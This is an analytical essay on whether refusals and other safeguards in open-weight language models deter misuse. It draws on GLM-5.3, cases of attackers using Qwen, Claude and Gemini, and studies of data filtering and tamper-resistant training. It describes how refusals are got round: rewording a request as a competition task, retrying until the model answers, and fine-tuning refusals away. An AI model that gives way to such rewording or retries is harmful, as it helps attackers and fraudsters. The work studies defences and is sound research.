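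On October 6, Nathan Lambert responded to the warnings about GLM-5.3 in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He agreed that the model had reached the level of ability that caused so much alarm when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. But the weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He suggested that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. He wrote that people who feared open weights had in effect made a testable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

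Later that month, researchers disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of hacks increased. Some people called this period "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He also conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software.

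Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 create a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert used this exploit to explain why ability doesn't lead directly to harm. A criminal with the same exploit would still have to lure people to the page, and finding the flaw is only one stage of an attack.

No public report up to early December 2026 seems to tie a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and an attack that began in September might not come to light for months. According to Blanco, Lambert expects a real answer to take years.

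GLM-5.3's refusals probably explain little of the lack of attacks. The tuned version accepted every attack scenario that Irregular gave it, and versions with the safeguards removed were available almost immediately. A more likely explanation is that attackers lack skill or time. Jason Baker, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint, pointed to a lack of skill in June, when GLM-5.2 was new. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, he says that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs seen so far "just aren't that good", and that the skill needed to use AI for attacks on a massive scale has not caught up with the desire to do so.

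Governments don't seem to be counting on refusals either. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for urgent work on defense. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from attackers.

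### Which models offenders use

Refusals can affect people who mean harm only if they use a model that refuses. Real cases suggest that many do, including some who could easily have avoided such a model.

In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported on a malicious program called LameHug that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. Once running, the program sent written descriptions of tasks to a language model and carried out the commands the model returned. These commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents from it. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

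The model was an ordinary tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen, which the program reached through Hugging Face's hosting service. A state hacking group could certainly have obtained a copy without the safeguards, but it didn't need one. Technicians list a computer's hardware and copy files every day, so a model that sees only those requests has no reason to refuse them. In the formula, these attackers did use a tuned version, but $c$ was close to zero. The obstacle they risked was Hugging Face cutting off their access.

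Skilled attackers have also chosen closed models with far more safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group presented the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic detected the group and closed its accounts. The group risked detection, presumably because Claude was better at the job than any model it could run itself.

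That reason weakens as open-weight models catch up. joshuasaxe181906 argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a privately run model at GLM-5.2's level could let criminals manage teams of hacking agents, much as Anthropic has documented with Claude, but without a company watching. On this view, past cases are a poor guide to what offenders will choose next.

Even criminals who pay for a model without safeguards may be getting a safety-tuned one. The seller of Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit, advertised it as a private, custom-built AI. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini.

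Baker told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals. They were evidently using the tuned version, since they had refusals to get round. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now use GLM-5.2 instead of buying purpose-built malicious models, prompts that defeat refusals, or stolen access to commercial services.

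This trade is good evidence that safeguards hinder some misusers, because they pay to get around them. But the customers are people who paid instead of giving up, so the trade doesn't show how many others gave up. Many customers were also trying to get into hosted services, where bans and filters may have been a bigger obstacle than the model's training. Prices in this market would be worth tracking, because a sharp fall after the release of a capable open-weight model would suggest that its refusals hindered misusers much less than the safeguards on hosted models.

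Threat reports can't show what share of offenders choose each kind of model. According to Blanco, Lambert points out that public information links most known attacks to closed models. One would expect this even if offenders used both kinds equally, because companies that host models can see their customers' requests, while nobody can see what happens on a criminal's own computer. If there were 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with private copies, and investigators identified the model in 30% of the hosted cases and 1% of the private ones, the published record would contain 30 attacks with hosted models and one with a private copy.

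### What people do after a refusal

In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group gave one of the few public accounts of what a misuser did after a model refused to help. It described a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that the hacker had already broken into. Gemini declined. The hacker then presented the same request as part of a hacking competition and received useful information. The refusal delayed the hacker by one rewritten message and led them to an excuse that they went on to use for other work.

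Sometimes people don't even have to reword the request. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers needed only a few repeat attempts to get an answer. This follows from the way models produce text, since decoding usually involves chance. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one answer:

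$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67$$

A refusal like that deters only people who give up almost immediately. There could be many of them, particularly among teenagers and people acting in anger, but they don't appear in threat reports because a company has no reason to investigate someone who asked one nasty question and left. Published cases therefore come almost entirely from people who persisted, and anyone who estimated $q$ from them would conclude that almost nobody gives up.

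Hosts' own records would instead overstate how many people refusals stop, because they can't show whether someone gave up or switched models. A count based on these records would also include people who lacked the skill to use an answer, and Baker's remarks suggest that such people are common among would-be hackers.

No published study seems to track whether people get the same help elsewhere after an AI model refuses them. Such a study could use a method from media research, in which volunteers let software on their devices record which websites and apps they visit. The software would also detect when an AI model refused a request, assign the request to a broad category such as harassment or fraud, and delete the text. Over the following week it would record whether the person reworded the request, tried another AI service, searched the web, downloaded a model or did none of these.

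The study would also need a comparison with people who asked for similar things and got an answer. Switching off refusals for half the volunteers would be unethical, but it is unnecessary because the model's replies are partly random. Before deleting a request, the software could send it to the same model ten more times, discard the replies unread and keep only the number of refusals. The model would refuse some requests about half the time. For the people who made those requests, getting a refusal or an answer would have been a matter of chance, and the study would not have caused the model to help anyone it would otherwise have refused. The researchers could then compare how many people in each group had obtained the help from any source by the end of the week. If nearly everyone who was refused had found an answer elsewhere, the refusals would have done little except delay them.

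With 200 people in each group, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, precise enough to tell whether refusals stop most casual misusers or hardly any. Finding 400 such people might take tens of thousands of volunteers, since few people make harmful requests and the model would always or never refuse many of those requests.

An ethics committee would have to approve the rules in advance. The software should never resend requests about child sexual abuse or weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Volunteers should know before they join what the software keeps, and in which emergencies, such as a threat to someone's life, the researchers would identify them. Some volunteers would behave better knowing they were recorded, so the study would probably miss some misuse. It should still catch impulsive requests reasonably well, because people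 often make them without thinking about who might see them.

Professional criminals would not volunteer for a study, but researchers could interview convicted ones. Criminologists have learned a good deal about locks and alarms by interviewing convicted burglars, and they could ask convicted fraudsters and hackers which models they used, what those models refused to do and how they responded. Some would exaggerate their skill, so the researchers should check their accounts against court records and seized computers. A seized computer may still hold the model its owner ran, and the download dates could show whether the owner tried a safety-tuned version before switching to one with the safeguards removed.

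## Whether sturdier safeguards would change the answer

Most of the evidence against safety tuning concerns refusals that somebody can remove in minutes. People who accept this evidence can still disagree about why the refusals are so weak. Some blame open weights themselves, arguing that no training by the developer can survive unlimited retraining by someone else. Others blame the training method, because developers train refusals only lightly and after the model has learned nearly everything it will know. If the second group is right, developers could build sturdier safeguards by starting earlier.

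### Hiding knowledge and leaving it out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a little further training can reverse it without teaching the model anything new. If the model's training data left out the subject, someone who wants its help has to supply the missing knowledge.

Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but it has worked poorly. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. It reports better evidence for filtering, the removal of harmful text from the data before the main training run.

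### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the others they first removed text on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

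The researchers measured the effect of the filtering with questions on topics close to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice version by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions and about as well on general tests. When the filtered models could not see the choices, they did no better than chance.

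O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (small updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after the main training run could withstand. Training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other safeguards in the comparison. An integrator is therefore much less likely to undo filtering by accident than to undo those safeguards.

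Even so, the attempt took only about 17 hours on two AI chips. The researchers accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get, because the documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. That might deter one person, but a well-funded group could pay, and if it shared the retrained model, others could use it without paying for the text themselves.

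Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards held up when the models were both trained further and given the text.

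An AI agent with web search could find such text, but its user could too, which limits how much the model adds. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models. If it is, a model's ignorance of a field would still slow a misuser down.

Lead researcher Kyle O'Brien calls filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, LessWrong). He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

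### The most dangerous gpt-oss OpenAI could make

Also in August 2025, OpenAI published a study in which it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

Further training brought the refusal rate close to 0% with little loss of ability. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI also trained it in biology and web browsing, it scored above the human experts.

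The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about equal to it on an outside group's tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

Hacking ability barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

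OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing a deliberately retrained version before release.

OpenAI also argued that the release added little risk, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. The comparison probably understated the other models' worst case, since OpenAI did not retrain them in the same way. But OpenAI acknowledged that a series of releases could each add little risk and together take open-weight models past a dangerous level. The results also cover a single model from 2025, and open-weight models have improved greatly since.

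### Why filtering worked in one case

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data. It removed hazardous material with filters built for an earlier model, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. After OpenAI trained the refusals out of both models, they did about equally well on biology, and OpenAI concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

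Casper and colleagues, who include the leaders of the *Deep Ignorance* study, think the difference shows that filtering can work but that its success may depend on the details. They can't be more precise because developers seldom publish how much data they removed. Across other studies, they find that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a niche topic or a tendency such as producing toxic text.

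The amount of data removed is a plausible explanation. If a fact appears in 100 documents and a developer drops half of them, the model is still trained on the other 50. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their chosen topics, and lost a good deal of harmless biology as well. They could accept that loss because they were not selling the models. The comparison with o4-mini may also have measured only the effect of cutting biology data, since o4-mini's training data could have gone through the same filter for hazardous material.

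More precise filtering might reduce the loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent reduction was only about 30 times. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the results may not carry over to GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights.

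### Hacking is harder to leave out

Most people never ask a model about dangerous viruses, so a developer can remove much of that material from the training data without losing many customers. Hacking is different because it relies on the same knowledge as programming and defending software. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding skills are useful for both legitimate work and attacks. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

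Another difficulty is that models can learn dangerous skills by attempting tasks, as well as from text. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2 on simulated tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. Filtering the text used in the main training run would probably not have prevented this. Filtering is therefore least useful against cyberattacks, the risk that caused the most alarm about open-weight models in 2026.

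### Refusals built to resist retraining

Developers could instead leave the knowledge in and try to make refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defenses, against nine kinds of modification. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted only modifications that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general test. Every model reached at least 0.74 after the modification that worked best on it.

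One defense lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test even before anyone modified it, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but early tests on two larger ones had similar results.

The defenses sometimes did better against much lighter retraining that used few harmful examples. In one test, a carefully adjusted defense reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A determined misuser has no reason to retrain so lightly, but an integrator might do about the same thing by accident if its training data contains a few bad examples.

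Inventors tend to get flattering results when they test their own defenses. Casper and colleagues write that inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while the best independent result they know of is resistance to only several hundred steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, warns that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. A safeguard that looks durable in these tests could therefore give even more false assurance than an ordinary refusal rate.

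The newest approach starts during the main training run. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and trained the model at regular intervals to become worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion weights, restoring the ability to predict such text took 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. For their smallest model, it took only three times as much, so the advantage grew with model size.

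Filtering alone failed after retraining on only about 100,000 tokens, and the stronger method failed after about 2.1 million, roughly one ten-thousandth of the original training data. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* was much higher, at 300 million tokens, partly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a small model predicted medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a larger model could answer specialist questions. A claim about how much retraining a safeguard survives therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

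Both explanations for weak refusals are partly right. Training that starts earlier and goes deeper makes a safeguard harder to undo. But in these studies, no safeguard withstood every combination of retraining and outside information, and anyone who has the weights can keep trying.

### Whether an ignorant model can recognize harm

The machine-learning researcher Kawin Ethayarajh objects that a model kept from learning about harm may fail to recognize malicious use. For example, a model that has learned nothing about poisons might fail to detect the danger and help someone write a letter ordering one.

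O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which safety-tuned models were sometimes easier to manipulate if toxic text had been removed from their training data. They suspect that a model needs some experience of bad behavior to avoid it, but that this doesn't apply to precise scientific knowledge.

Rathi and Radford tested how filtering medical text from a model's pretraining data affects its ability to learn refusals. They trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model pretrained without individual medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model pretrained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

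The successful model may have learned only to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, as this explanation would predict. That ability is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for judging a person's purpose, so a model that refuses every question about poisons will refuse doctors as well as poisoners. For harms that need no specialist knowledge, such as romance scams, a developer has little to filter out, and a model that didn't understand deceit would be worse at refusing to help with them.

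### Delaying or withholding the weights

If no safeguard reliably survives release, a developer can still decide whether and when to release a model. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights until August 28 for further safety tests. In the meantime, trusted partners could use the model. Z.ai wrote in the model card that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws.

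A researcher at Concordia AI thought Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as the reason for delaying open weights. In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the researcher calls the delay a sign that Chinese risk management is becoming more sophisticated. Concordia co-wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer.

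A two-week delay gives trusted partners little time to find and repair flaws in widely used software, and it did not stop stripped versions from appearing soon after the release. The full model's license differs from the MIT license that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), the new license requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That could influence a few very large hosts, but the requirement does not apply to someone who downloads the weights for private use.

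Meta reportedly goes further and withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. Withholding a model is the one safeguard that users can't remove, unless they steal the weights. But the policy's effect depends on what counts as sufficient. If Meta accepted refusal training, which users can remove, it could release a dangerous model and still comply. Outsiders also can't tell whether Meta applies the policy unless it publishes its assessments, which it has not always done.

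Withholding a model also loses all the benefits of releasing it, and it may give defenders only a little extra time because a rival may soon publish an equally capable one.

### What would change for each purpose

Sturdier refusals would protect ordinary users better, mainly because they would survive an integrator's harmless fine-tuning. Filtering training data would not replace refusals, because a model needs no rare knowledge to encourage self-harm or talk to a child about sex. Filtering out a subject that people often ask about could even harm them. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models health questions, some replies were fluent but false, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

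**Slowing misuse.** Filtering the training data could largely replace refusals as the main safeguard against biological weapons. Thousands of people can strip a model's refusals, but a filtered model would still lack the knowledge until somebody collected specialist text, retrained the model and shared it. Filtering offers much less protection against hacking, and it would make almost no difference to fraud and harassment. Sturdier refusals would help if they delayed the first stripped copy, but so far refusals haven't delayed it for long.

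**Limiting liability.** Better safeguards would help developers that use them and hurt those that don't. A claimant who now struggles to name a safer design could point to filtering the training data, which took less than 1% of the training computation in *Deep Ignorance*. The developer could reply that the main drawback is a less useful model. In Europe, better safeguards would make it easier for a developer of a model with systemic risk to meet the Code of Practice's requirement for robust safeguards.

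**Setting norms.** Filtering can't replace refusals here, because a model that doesn't know an answer gives the user no sign that the request was unacceptable and gives a platform no refusal to check. Sturdier safeguards would also make a developer's choices, good or bad, harder for others to reverse. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that developers can also use filtering to remove selected historical events and viewpoints. Perplexity was able to train DeepSeek's R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but if DeepSeek had left the subject out of the training data, Perplexity would have had to teach the model about it first.
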